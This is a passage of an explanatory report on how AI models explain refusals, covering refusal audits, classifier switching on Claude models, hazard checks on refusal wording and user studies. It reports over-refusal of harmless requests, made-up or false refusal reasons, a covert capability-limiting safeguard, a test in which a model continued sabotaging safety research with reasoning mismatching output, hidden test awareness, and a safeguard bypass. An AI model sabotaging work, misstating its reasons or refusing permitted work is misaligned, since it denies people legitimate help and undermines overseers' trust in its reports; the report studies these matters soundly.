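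The companies largely agree on tone. Askell and Carlsmith list among the signs of an over-cautious assistant lecturing or moralising when nobody asked and assuming bad intent on thin evidence. These rules still allow the assistant to give an ethical reason if the user wants one. Anthropic also notes that some of its models for specialised uses don't fully fit the constitution, so an operator that uses one of them can't assume that every provision on declining requests applies.

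## Recording what deployed assistants say and whether it is the true reason

The specifications describe how assistants should refuse. To find out what assistants tell people, an auditor has to send them requests, save the replies and sort the reasons. Li and colleagues did this in 2026 with 16 models from six developers, and most of their method is worth copying. But such an audit records only the reason an assistant gives, which may be unrelated to why the request failed.

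### Collecting and coding refusals

Li and colleagues needed requests that most models would refuse. They took 132 from SORRY-Bench, a test set of harmful requests, and 68 from a collection of real chatbot conversations. The requests covered 14 categories of harm, including violent crime, hate and intellectual property. The team started with ten from each category so that the most common kinds of harm wouldn't dominate.

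Every model received all 200 requests, which produced 3,200 replies. The models complied fully with 17% of the requests and partly with 4%. In another 2% of cases, a safety filter blocked the request and returned only an error. The remaining 77%, or about 2,460 replies, were refusals, and Li and colleagues coded the reason each one gave. Of these refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, such as harm or illegality, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the model's own rules or guidelines, and 1% claimed that the model was unable to do the task.

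Individual models differed widely from these averages. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, and two of Meta's Llama models gave none in 77% and 68%. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical grounds in 92%. The three models that mostly gave no reason were among the oldest in the audit. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 apologised in at most 4%. An audit should therefore record the exact model and date, because its results may not hold for the next version.

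Li and colleagues used only harmful requests, so their figures don't show what assistants tell users after a mistaken refusal. An auditor studying over-refusal would need to add harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as the shopkeeper's question about shoplifting methods.

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, audited GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek every two weeks by asking them to repeat harmless passages from Wikipedia articles about 421 social issues. Refusal rates were low, between 1.2% and 3.9%, but they changed without any announcement. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing far more text about Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion. A single audit in July would have missed both changes. Dai and colleagues note that the changes coincided with political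 events, but they can't show that the events caused them.

### Measuring agreement between coders

Two members of Li's team independently coded the same 100 replies. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases in which the coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share in which they would agree if each assigned codes at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The two coders had a kappa of 1 for the ground for refusal.

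Von Recum and colleagues' labellers agreed far less often than Li and colleagues' coders, but they had sixteen categories and often had to guess. Li and colleagues had four codes, including "no reason", which a coder could use for a bare "Sorry, I can't help with that" instead of guessing. Their coders had also helped to write the coding rules over three practice rounds in which they discussed their disagreements, so new coders given the same rules would probably agree less often.

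Coding thousands of replies by hand is slow, so Li and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.5, code the full set after testing it against the human codes. It matched the humans on the reason for refusal in 72 of 77 cases, with a kappa of 0.86. It also matched them in 74 of 77 cases on whether the assistant had given an explanation before refusing, but with a kappa of only 0.55. Such explanations are so rare that a judge that always answered "no" would nearly always be right. An auditor should report both figures, since raw agreement can be high even when the judge is poor.

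The judge's errors matter most for the smallest groups. It made five mistakes in 77, an error rate of about 6.5%, which is as large as the share of refusals that referred to policy. The finding that ethical grounds far outnumber missing reasons is safe, but the 6% and 1% figures are rough.

### Why these codes don't match the four designs

Like von Recum and colleagues, Li and colleagues sorted refusals by their ground, not by how precisely they identify the problem. Any of their codes can go with a vague refusal or a precise one, as these invented replies to the chemistry teacher show:

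| Ground | Vague refusal | Precise refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Sorry, I can't help with that." | "I can't help with the nitrogen triiodide demonstration." |
| Ethics | "That could hurt someone." | "Nitrogen triiodide could injure a student." |
| Policy | "My guidelines don't allow that." | "My guidelines don't allow instructions for nitrogen triiodide." |
| Inability | "I don't have that information." | "I don't have a procedure for nitrogen triiodide." |

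The 23% of refusals with no reason may not all be uniform templates, because some may have named the task that the model declined. The 70% with ethical grounds are not necessarily all more informative than a template, because a model may call every request harmful. The policy code covers both vague mentions of "my guidelines" and citations of a specific rule, such as rule 12, so at most 6% of refusals cite a specific rule.

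Partial help causes another mismatch. If the assistant wrote up eleven demonstrations and explained why it had left out the twelfth, Li and colleagues would count the reply as partial compliance and would not code the explanation. This leaves a large gap for anyone studying safe completions.

An auditor who wants to compare the four designs should therefore code the ground and the precision of each refusal separately. For precision, the auditor records the narrowest thing the refusal identifies: nothing, a policy area, a published rule or a particular part of the request. It also helps to repeat a sample of the requests with the restricted part swapped for another, and to send each version several times because models vary their wording. When Li and colleagues sent 138 of their requests a second time, the frequency of features such as apologies changed by about three percentage points on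 average.

### Reasons returned to software

When a classifier blocks a request, the assistant may write nothing. The only explanation is then in the data that the developer's service returns to the operator's software. Li and colleagues did not code these cases, although they considered them the barest refusals.

An auditor of Claude models can count the policy labels, such as "cyber" or "bio", that Anthropic attaches to classifier refusals. The accompanying sentence is less useful for counting because Anthropic may reword it at any time. If the operator has arranged for another model to answer the blocked request, the response also marks where the switch happened and gives the label for the refusal that caused it.

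Later turns are easier to misread. For about an hour after a handover, Anthropic's service may send further requests directly to the replacement model. Since no model refuses on those turns, the response contains no handover mark or label. A person could ask a blocked question about viruses, then ask for a cake recipe, and get the recipe from the weaker replacement model without any stated reason. The response's usage data shows the replacement, but an auditor who saved only the text would attribute the recipe to the wrong model.

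Even the source of a refusal can be unclear. In a billing guide for programmers, Anthropic explains that its software uses the same "refusal" code whether a classifier blocked the request or the model declined, and that a label identifies the classifier. But some classifier refusals have no label, so a missing label doesn't prove that the model declined. According to *Fallbacks*, a guide from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the institute's testing software displays Anthropic's refusal code as "content_filter", so an auditor might think a filter blocked the request even if the model declined.

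Other large providers use different formats. In 2025, Microsoft's Azure service rated hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on a four-level severity scale, and marked blocked answers with the code "content_filter". Google's Gemini service rated the probability that text belonged to a harmful category. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate service for checking text, gave each category a score between 0 and 1. Amazon's guardrails could report the category, the filter's confidence and which of the operator's banned words had matched. These formats change, so operators should check the current ones.

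A "high" rating from Google meant the filter was fairly sure the content was harmful, while a "high" rating from Microsoft meant the content was severe. An operator who reported both as "your request was extremely harmful" would misrepresent Google's rating. Of these signals, only Amazon's matched word identifies an element of the request.

### The classifiers on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small number of vetted partners could use, but with more safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the two models' abilities and risks, the new classifiers covered four areas:

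- cybersecurity
- biology and chemistry
- distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs
- the development of frontier AI models

As Fortune (2026) reported at the launch, an older and less powerful model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer most of the blocked requests.

After a block, operators' software received a refusal with a policy label, while people using Anthropic's own apps saw a notice that the model had switched and a label naming the model that wrote the answer. The notice and label show users clearly what happened, but are much less helpful about why. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including saved memories, uploaded files and web search results. It suggests editing the previous message and trying again, which won't help if a file triggered the block.

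The fourth area initially worked differently. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the model would give deliberately weakened answers to people developing leading AI models, without telling them. Anthropic had disclosed this in a paragraph of the 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After a day of angry criticism from researchers and software developers, the company apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. Requests in this area now go to another model, with a notice, as in the other areas.

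In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic argued that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can cover a narrower set of requests and so make fewer mistakes. This is a real advantage, but users had no way to confirm it. An engineer who received a weakened answer by mistake would probably have blamed the model or the prompt, and wouldn't have known to report it. Li and colleagues' method would have missed these cases too, because a weakened answer looks like compliance.

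The visible classifiers also made many mistakes. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* cites a report that a session was blocked when the user had typed only "hello!". Another user couldn't get help editing a résumé for a job in application security, and the immunologist Derya Unutmaz complained that the word "cancer" alone raised a biosecurity flag. Such anecdotes don't show how common the problem was. Anthropic's early data showed no switch in more than 95% of sessions, but on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical programming tasks, 20.9% of the attempts in Anthropic's own evaluation set off a safeguard and switched to Opus 4.8. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article on DeepLearning.AI, reports that independent testers couldn't fully evaluate the model for the same reason.

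Many of these mistakes were deliberate in a sense. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless. This "safety margin" makes harmful requests less likely to get through, and Anthropic made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Anthropic has since tightened Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards and loosened its biology safeguards. In June, researchers at Amazon found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for nearly three weeks. It returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company loosened the biology classifier in August. The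 classifier had originally blocked almost every question about biology. After the change, Fable 5 could answer more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork, but still not virology, toxicology or molecular design. In testing, biology-related switches fell by about 85%.

This implies that about 85 of every 100 biology questions the original classifier diverted were ones Anthropic would later allow. All 100 fell under the same policy area, biology, so a student revising for an exam and a person trying to modify a virus would have received the same category-level reason.

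The explanation also depends on which model the user chose. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Claude Opus 5 doesn't switch to another model for biology questions. The more capable Opus 5.5 does, and it switches to Opus 5. A virologist could therefore ask Opus 5.5 a question, see a notice that the model had switched, and get an answer from a model that would have accepted the question directly, so the reason "I can't help with virology" would be false.

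### Whether the stated reason is the real one

A stated reason can be wrong about which component refused, which rule was behind the refusal, or which part of the request triggered it.

An assistant is likely to misidentify which component made a decision if the user asks it to explain a classifier's decision. Suppose Opus 5 has taken over a conversation and the user asks, "Why wouldn't you answer before?" Opus 5 didn't make that decision. It can read the conversation, see that the question was about toxicology and make a sensible guess, but it may present the guess as a memory of its own reasoning. The label that the operator's software received from the classifier is better evidence.

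Claims about rules are easier to check if the assistant names the rule. If it cites rule 12, the auditor can check that the rule exists and covers the request. "My guidelines don't allow that" gives the auditor nothing to look up. Li and colleagues coded such claims as policy grounds without checking whether the guidelines existed. A model can make up a convincing rule as easily as a convincing book title, so an operator that wants rule citations should have its software pick the rule from a fixed list. Even a genuine rule may not be the cause of the refusal. In the case of the estate agents in Plano, the assistant cited privacy for a request that the privacy rule didn't restrict.

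An auditor can test a claim that one element caused a refusal by removing that element. If the assistant blames the nitrogen triiodide, the auditor deletes that line and sends the other eleven demonstrations. If the assistant refused all ten attempts with the line and refuses none of ten without it, the triiodide very probably did cause the refusals. If it still refuses nine times out of ten, the stated reason was false or incomplete. It would be incomplete if the request had two problems, each enough to cause a refusal, so the auditor should also send the triiodide demonstration alone. If the assistant refuses this too, the triiodide was a real obstacle, and so was something else in the list.

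This test identifies which part of the request led to the refusal, but not why. The assistant may have objected to the explosive itself or only to its name. Describing the substance without naming it would help to tell which, as would using the name in a harmless request, such as a question about how to spell it.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but Anthropic blocks requests for Claude's verbatim reasoning to stop competitors from copying it, and offers a summary instead. A person can still ask Claude "why did you do that?", but the answer is a new explanation with the same problems.

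Anthropic can read the full reasoning and has tested whether it matches what users see. For the system card, one model put Claude through about 2,900 simulated situations and another judged its behaviour, including whether its reasoning would surprise in an important way someone who had read only the final answer. Mythos 5 produced such mismatches about as often as two other recent Claude models and much less often than the older Sonnet 4.6, but its reasoning was harder to follow than theirs. The scores don't show how many stated reasons are false, because they are mainly useful for comparing models and the situations weren't designed to test refusals.

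The UK AI Security Institute found much larger mismatches under more artificial conditions. It gave models a record of an AI agent that had started to sabotage safety research, and had them continue the agent's work. Mythos 5 continued the sabotage 14% of the time. In those cases, when the record included reasoning, the model's reasoning and its visible output disagreed 69% of the time. The figure was 68% for Mythos Preview, 15% for Opus 4.7 and zero for Opus 4.8. The institute cautions that models may never face such a situation in real use, and covering up sabotage is very different from declining to write a handout. Still, the wide range suggests that an auditor can't assume one model's explanations are reliable because a similar model's are.

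Even if an assistant's stated reason for refusing matches its written reasoning, that doesn't settle whether it is the true reason. When Anthropic examined Mythos 5's internal activity, it found signs that the model was aware of being tested even when its written reasoning didn't mention this. A model's reasons for refusing could also be missing from its written reasoning. The removal test avoids this problem because it depends only on what the assistant does.

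### What each kind of refusal can truthfully explain

A uniform template is nearly always truthful because it claims so little. How far an assistant can go beyond the template depends on what refused the request:

| What refused | Category-level reason | Rule citation | Element-level reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes, though it may name the wrong area | If the rule exists and covers the request | If removing the named part changes the result |
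| A classifier that returns a label | Yes, as a suspicion | If the developer links each label to a published rule | Not from the label alone |
| A filter for banned words | If the operator groups the words by area | If the operator publishes the rule | Yes, the matched word |
| An operator's instruction | If the operator permits it | Usually not, because the instruction is private | If the operator permits it |

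Operators could get element-level reasons from a classifier by resending a blocked request in pieces, as the teacher could with the handout. But Anthropic counts every refusal against the operator's usage limits, and it charges for some refusals to discourage people from probing its safeguards in bulk.

The label can support a good category-level reason if the operator words it carefully, for example, "An automatic check flagged this conversation as possibly involving restricted biology, so a different model is answering. Harmless questions sometimes trigger the check, and the cause may be in a file or an earlier message." Writing "Your request was about biological weapons" would be an overstatement. The first message is longer than most refusals, but every part of it is true, and it lets the student with the exam know to check files and earlier messages as well as the last question.

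## Checking a reason for hazardous detail

A stated reason can be true and still reveal dangerous information. Whoever drafts or approves the reason can check for this by comparing it with the request and marking any information the reader did not already have.

### Repeating, confirming and supplying

The words of a reason can relate to the request in three ways:

- Repeating gives back what the user wrote and says nothing new about it.
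- Confirming tells the user that something they wrote is the dangerous part. The words are old but the fact is new.
- Supplying adds a name, number, cause or other fact that the request did not contain.

The check is to compare the draft with the request and any earlier messages and files from the conversation. The first step is to mark every fact in the draft that the user's text doesn't contain, because the draft supplies it. The second is to imagine that a different item in the request had been the restricted one. If the draft would have to change, it confirms which item matters, and the part that would change is marked too. Anything left unmarked only repeats what the user provided.

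A marked part is not necessarily leakage. "I can't help with this because it's illegal" states a fact about the law, but that fact wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. Someone who knows the subject should judge whether each marked part would help a person do harm, delete the parts that would, and check the draft again.

A refusal can add hazardous detail in ways that are easy to miss. If a user describes a substance in everyday words and the refusal gives its technical name, the user gains a search term. If the user lists five items and the assistant offers to help with four, the offer confirms that the fifth is the hazardous one, even if the stated reason is vague. The check should therefore cover the whole refusal.

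### The four wordings compared

Suppose someone clearing out a shed lists five liquids, here called A to E, and asks for a cleaning recipe that uses them all. Liquids B and D give off a poisonous gas when mixed, the developer restricts instructions for making that gas, and the assistant refuses the whole request.

| Draft | Repeats | Confirms | Supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry, I can't help with that." | Nothing | Something here is restricted | Nothing |
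| "I can't help with this because it involves poisonous gas." | Nothing | Something here is restricted | The liquids can produce a poisonous gas |
| "I can't help with this because of rule 9 in our published policy, on making poisonous gases." | Nothing | Something here is restricted | The same fact, and anything in the text of rule 9 |
| "I can't help with this because of liquids B and D." | The names of B and D | B and D are the problem | Nothing |

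Although vague, the category-level reason reveals that the danger is a gas, which the user never mentioned. The element-level reason contains no new words, but it identifies one of ten possible pairs of liquids. Neither reveals both which liquids matter and what they do. "I can't help with this because B and D give off a poisonous gas" reveals both, so combining two acceptable reasons may produce an unacceptable message.

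For an honest person, though, the combined message is a good safety warning. One of OpenAI's commitments for ChatGPT is easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. If the bottles already carry the warning, hiding it protects nobody, and the assistant should say plainly that B and D must not be mixed. If few people know about the reaction, a safer draft would be, "I can't give you a recipe for these. Some of them may be dangerous together, so please don't mix any of them." This keeps the person safe without revealing which pair makes the gas.

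### When naming the item gives something away

The refusal "I can't reproduce the full lyrics of that song" identifies the restricted element exactly but reveals none of the protected text. The person who asked already knows which song they want, and learning that it is under copyright doesn't give them the lyrics.

In biology or chemistry, the hard part may be knowing which of several possibilities works. Someone with ten candidate ingredients may need only to learn which one to pursue. An element-level reason would then reveal the answer, even though the user had typed that ingredient's name.

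Whether a reason is hazardous depends on what it adds to the user's request as well as on the subject matter. If a user asks for a former colleague's home address, "I can't share her home address" is harmless because it only repeats the request. Adding "because she has a protective order" could tell a stalker that she has gone to court. Even in chemistry, if a user asks for the recipe for a named explosive, a refusal that repeats the name doesn't reveal how to make it.

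A category-level reason can give the user information when the request doesn't mention the category. If a user asks how to build a bomb, the word "explosives" adds nothing. If a user pastes an unlabelled genetic sequence and asks how long it is, "this involves biology" also adds nothing, but "this involves biological weapons" might be what the user hoped to find out. In OpenAI's example of the three chemicals, even a template would confirm the user's guess.

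### How much a refusal confirms

The number of bits in a message, as counted for the chemistry teacher, shows how far it narrows a list. How strongly a refusal confirms a guess depends also on how often the assistant refuses harmless requests. Bayes' rule gives the relationship in terms of odds, which are the chance that the guess is right divided by the chance that it is wrong:

odds after refusal = odds before × P(refusal if dangerous) / P(refusal if harmless)

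Suppose that a person thinks there is a 20% chance that a substance is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 4. The assistant refuses 95% of questions about dangerous substances and 30% of similar questions about harmless ones. A refusal multiplies the odds by about 3.2 and raises the person's estimate to 44%. If the assistant refuses only 2% of the harmless questions, the multiplier is 47.5 and the estimate rises to 92%. (These rates are hypothetical.)

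A more accurate assistant reveals more each time it refuses. A developer that has just made a biology classifier more precise should therefore recheck its refusal messages, because wording that revealed little before may now reveal more. This doesn't justify over-refusal, which would burden every honest chemist to obscure a few answers. Users can also learn from refusals over repeated attempts, so a reviewer should consider what a series of messages would reveal together.

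If the assistant refuses dangerous and harmless questions of a certain kind equally often, the multiplier is 1 and a refusal is no evidence of whether the question is dangerous. US government agencies have used this approach for about fifty years.

### The precedent in freedom-of-information law

The US Freedom of Information Act lets people request records from federal agencies, which may withhold material under nine exemptions, such as those for national security and personal privacy. The statute, published in govinfo's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees § 552*, requires an agency to release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The agency must mark how much it deleted and under which exemption, at the point of deletion if possible. It may omit the mark only if including it would harm the interest that the exemption protects.

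Such a mark cites a rule and shows where it applied, without describing what is missing. An assistant could do the same in a safe completion by writing "[quantities left out under rule 12]" where the quantities would have appeared. This would be a little more specific than OpenAI's notice about legal omissions, which names the type of content but need not show where it was. The writer would still have to check the mark, because its position or length can reveal something about the missing content. For example, a black bar over a name may be too short to fit one suspect's name but the right length for another's.

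The law also requires an agency to give the mark unless it can identify a particular harm, whereas Anthropic lets Claude withhold its reasons whenever that is prudent.

If a requester sues, a court may demand more than marks. Robert Vaughn, a law professor, asked for the government's evaluations of how agencies managed their staff, which probably ran to many hundreds of pages. The government claimed that three exemptions covered the documents, with little more than an official's opinion as support. In *Vaughn v. Rosen*, Judge Wilkey (1973) rejected this general claim and required an itemised index, now called a Vaughn index, that ties each justification to a portion of a document. He reasoned that a person who cannot see a document can hardly dispute how the government describes it. He also expected that an index could usually be detailed enough without revealing the secret information.

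Courts don't always require the index. In one case summarised by the US Department of Justice, the withheld information was just a number, and the court found that an index would not have helped the requester. An AI can say "I've left out the third step" or "I've left out the temperatures" when it refuses, but it likewise has nothing to itemise if the whole answer would have been one number.

Sometimes even admitting that a record exists would reveal the secret. In 1975, news organisations reported that the Hughes Glomar Explorer, supposedly a private research vessel, belonged to the US government. The journalist Harriet Ann Phillippi asked the CIA for records of its efforts to keep the story out of the press. As the US National Archives' Office of Government Information Services (2024) explains, confirming that the records existed would have officially acknowledged a classified project.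 The CIA replied that it could "neither confirm nor deny" their existence, and such a reply is now called a Glomar response.

In *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency*, Judge Wright (1976) treated a simple yes or no on whether the records existed as the document that the CIA was withholding. He didn't require a Vaughn index at that stage, since an index of the records would have revealed that they existed. But he sent the case back because the lower court had relied on secret statements before requiring the CIA to explain publicly, in as much detail as possible, why it could neither confirm nor deny that the records existed.

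An assistant's Glomar response to the question about the three chemicals might be, "I don't say whether particular combinations have weapons uses, even when they don't." A published policy could explain why. The response is an honest alternative to the false answer that OpenAI permits, provided the assistant also gives it to people whose guesses are wrong.

Agencies cannot use a Glomar response to hide what they have already admitted. EPIC's *Federal Appeals Court Rejects "Neither Confirm Nor Deny" Defense for Government Secrecy* (2013), a notice from a privacy group, describes a ruling that the CIA had to respond to a request about drone strikes because it had acknowledged having documents. In a case about the National Security Agency, widespread news reports of a partnership were not enough to rule out a Glomar response, because the agency had acknowledged nothing. The same distinction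 helps in deciding what a reader "already had". If the assistant identified liquid B as hazardous two messages ago, saying so again reveals nothing new, but a user who has only read a rumour about B would still learn something from a confirmation.

The Act also lets an agency treat records as outside the Act if a suspect doesn't know about a criminal investigation and revealing that the records exist could interfere with it. This resembles OpenAI's rule allowing false answers about some secrets. However, Congress lets agencies do this in only three situations and requires them to report each year how often they deny requests this way. A developer could publish a similar count without revealing any individual case.

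The comparison fails in several respects. An agency knows what is in its files, but an assistant may be mistaken about which substance is dangerous, so its confirmation is weaker evidence (though a user might trust it anyway). Officials have days or weeks to consider a request, and a judge can read the secret material in private, whereas an assistant replies in seconds and usually nobody reviews the reply. Vaughn had never seen the documents, but an assistant's user wrote the request, so an element-level reason can often just quote the user, which makes it safer than an entry in a Vaughn index. The precedent fits a safe completion better, because there the assistant is withholding material the user hasn't seen.

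### How safe-completion training scores hazardous content

The check can also be compared with the training method OpenAI used for GPT-5, which *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes. Earlier training taught models to judge whether a request seemed malicious and then either answer fully or refuse. As a result, OpenAI's o3 could answer one technical question in full and refuse another that sought the same information but sounded more sinister.

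Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. The model first learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, high-level guidance without operational detail, and a refusal with a brief reason and alternatives. It then practises on further prompts, and two scoring models rate each final response between 0 and 1. One rates safety (*s*), which falls with the severity of any violation of OpenAI's content policy, and the other rates helpfulness (*h*). The reward is their product:

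*r* = *h* × *s*

A seriously hazardous response gets a safety score of 0 and therefore no reward, however helpful it is. A safe refusal can still get a good reward, because the helpfulness score counts constructive alternatives and "transparent, well-reasoned refusals". So the model has an incentive to give reasons, as long as they are safe.

Multiplying helpfulness by safety also allows small trade-offs. Suppose a refusal with a category-level reason scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving a reward of 0.6. A more specific reason raises helpfulness to 0.7 but reveals a minor detail that lowers safety to 0.9. Its reward is 0.63, so training would slightly favour the more specific reason. If the detail were serious enough to lower safety to 0.5, the reward would fall to 0.35. These scores are invented, and Yuan and colleagues don't score the stated reason separately from the rest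 of the response.

For requests about wrongdoing, the test in OpenAI's policy is whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harm, through troubleshooting or ideas as well as instructions. Confirming to someone which of their ingredients matters is a kind of troubleshooting, so it could count as a violation.

The examples in Yuan and colleagues' paper pass the check fairly well. In one, a user asks whether he could pay for gum and walk out with earbuds in his bag without anyone stopping him. The model explains that this is illegal and can have serious consequences, but doesn't say whether anyone would stop him. When GPT-5 refuses a technical question about fireworks, it lists the specifications it won't provide, all of which the user had named.

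Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four responses to each. They compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training, and compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differed in many other ways too. Three to five people, who did not see OpenAI's policy, judged each pair of responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour drawn at random from the same pool. The table combines these human ratings with an automated measure from 620 prompts about biological risks.

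| Measure | Refusal training | Safe-completion training |
|---|---|---|
| Responses people rated safe, experimental models | 87% | 90% |
| Responses people found more helpful, experimental models | 30% | 53% |
| Responses people rated safe, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% |
| Responses people found more helpful, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 32% | 56% |
| Moderate or high harm among unsafe biology responses, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 42.7% | 14.7% |

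On the biology prompts, the experimental models were about equally safe, and safe-completion training raised helpfulness by roughly half a point on a four-point scale. The model trained this way was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit acts, although Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably mild.

These results favour safe completion over plain refusal but provide little evidence about reasons. The automated helpfulness scale gives 1 to an outright refusal, 2 to safety education and 3 to a partial answer or useful alternatives. It has no level for a refusal that gives a clear explanation but no other help, so the gains could have come entirely from the alternatives.

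Later work suggests that being vague is not enough to make an answer safe. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 tasks, each written in benign, ambiguous and malicious versions. When models answered ambiguous requests in high-level terms, an automated grader judged the answers unsafe 58% of the time, compared with 19% when models turned the request into a safer task and helped with that. Direct answers were judged unsafe slightly less often than high-level ones, at 52%, perhaps because models keep to generalities when a topic is especially risky. An answer with no procedure can still explain a mechanism or a weak point.

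GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, often produced unsafe detail even though it could recognise, when asked separately, that the same request called for a limited answer or a refusal. Uppaal and colleagues used synthetic prompts and automated grading, and saw too few refusals to report a rate. The finding is still a reason not to pad a refusal with a general account of why something is dangerous. Advice on disposing of old chemicals would help the person with the shed more than an outline of how cleaning liquids react.

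### Leaks in refusals and visible reasoning

A refusal can contain the information it is meant to withhold. For example, the reply "I can't tell you that the price is 40" would fail the check because the number isn't in the request.

An assistant can't quote a value it never receives. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, studied AI agents that handle confidential data shared between companies. Protected fields reached the model in all 105 cases when the restriction was only an instruction in the prompt, and in none of 105 when software removed them first. Values outside the named fields still got through in all seven cases tested. An operator can use the same approach to protect customer records, but it is less useful for chemistry the model learned in training, because there is no field to remove.

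There is little evidence on how often refusals contain hazardous knowledge. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that 114 refusals, or 0.58% of the total, were labeled "harmful" in one training dataset for safety classifiers. This figure reflects how that dataset was put together, so it can't be read as the rate in deployed assistants.

The risk is greater when users can see the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In *Beyond Safe Answers*, Yun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model two sets of harmful requests. The reasoning was unsafe even though the final answer was safe in 25.2% of responses to one set and 15.0% of responses to the other. A model might, for instance, work through a hazardous method before deciding to refuse. These rates come from one small model, and another model did the grading, so they may not apply to leading assistants.

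Confidential information can leak in the same way. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026), between 3% and 49% of complete replies, depending on the model, contained protected information in the reasoning but not in the answer.

OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning partly because it may include discussion of rule-breaking answers, and partly for competitive reasons. It may show users a summary, but a summary can also reveal what the answer withholds. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never revealed a password in its answers to unauthorised users but often revealed it in summaries of its reasoning. Safe-completion training doesn't directly address this, because its scoring models receive only the prompt and the final response. An operator that displays reasoning or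 summaries should therefore run the check on them as well as on the refusal.

Automated tools can help with the volume but are poor at finding the words to remove. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 safety classifiers on prompts, reasoning and final responses. The best scored 84% on judging whether reasoning was safe, measured by F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. When the classifiers had to identify the passage that justified the judgement, the best score for overlap with the annotated text was about 15%. Such a classifier could flag drafts for review, but someone who knows the subject would still have to find the hazardous phrase and decide whether the user already had it.

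## Testing whether users understand the reason

A reason can be true and free of hazardous detail and still leave the user unsure what to do next, so refusals need to be tested with people. Researchers have done this several times since 2024, but they have mostly asked how people felt about a refusal, not what they learned from it. The chemistry teacher might find a courteous message satisfactory and then delete the wrong demonstration. The teacher might also be annoyed by a refusal that says "because of the nitrogen triiodide demonstration" but know exactly which line to delete.

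### Refusals with and without a reason

In 2024, Wester and colleagues compared four ways a model can deny a request. One study covered requests the model couldn't fulfill, and another covered requests that policy forbade. One style was a brief denial with no reason. The other three offered facts, an opinion about the request, or a diversion to something else. Participants found the brief denial more frustrating than the others and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated the diversion.

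Zheng and colleagues ran a larger experiment in 2025, with 480 people in the United States. Each participant used four chatbots, which covered dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy, and asked each one two prepared questions, one with a benign motive and one with a malicious motive. A participant who asked how to make fire without matches, for example, might play a camper or a criminal who wants to burn evidence. For some participants, the chatbots answered the benign questions in full and refused the malicious ones, while for the rest they did the reverse.

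Everyone therefore rated four full answers and four refusals, which makes 3,840 ratings in all. The four refusals were a bare refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a redirection (which declines but offers related help) and "partial compliance", a vague answer that leaves out anything the user could act on. Participants rated each response on scales from 1 to 7 as soon as they had read it. These are the average ratings implied by Zheng and colleagues' statistical model:

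| Response | Satisfaction | Helpfulness | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 5.38 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 3.96 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 2.30 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 2.59 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Bare refusal | 2.07 | 1.70 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

Adding an explanation to a bare refusal raised ratings of satisfaction by 0.77 points, transparency by 1.53 and ethical appropriateness by 0.91, and lowered frustration by 0.54. A bare refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points compared with a full answer, and the explanation restored less than a quarter of that loss, though it restored more than half of the lost transparency. People evidently noticed that the assistant was more open with them, but they still hadn't got what they asked for.

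An explanation raised satisfaction by 0.78 points for participants with a benign motive and 0.74 for those with a malicious one, so its benefit hardly depended on motive. Motive mattered more for partial compliance, which lowered satisfaction relative to a full answer by 0.76 points when the motive was benign and 2.05 when it was malicious. Perhaps participants playing a villain looked harder for the missing details. Zheng and colleagues report that motive has a negligible effect on perceptions, which is true of the averages but not of partial compliance.

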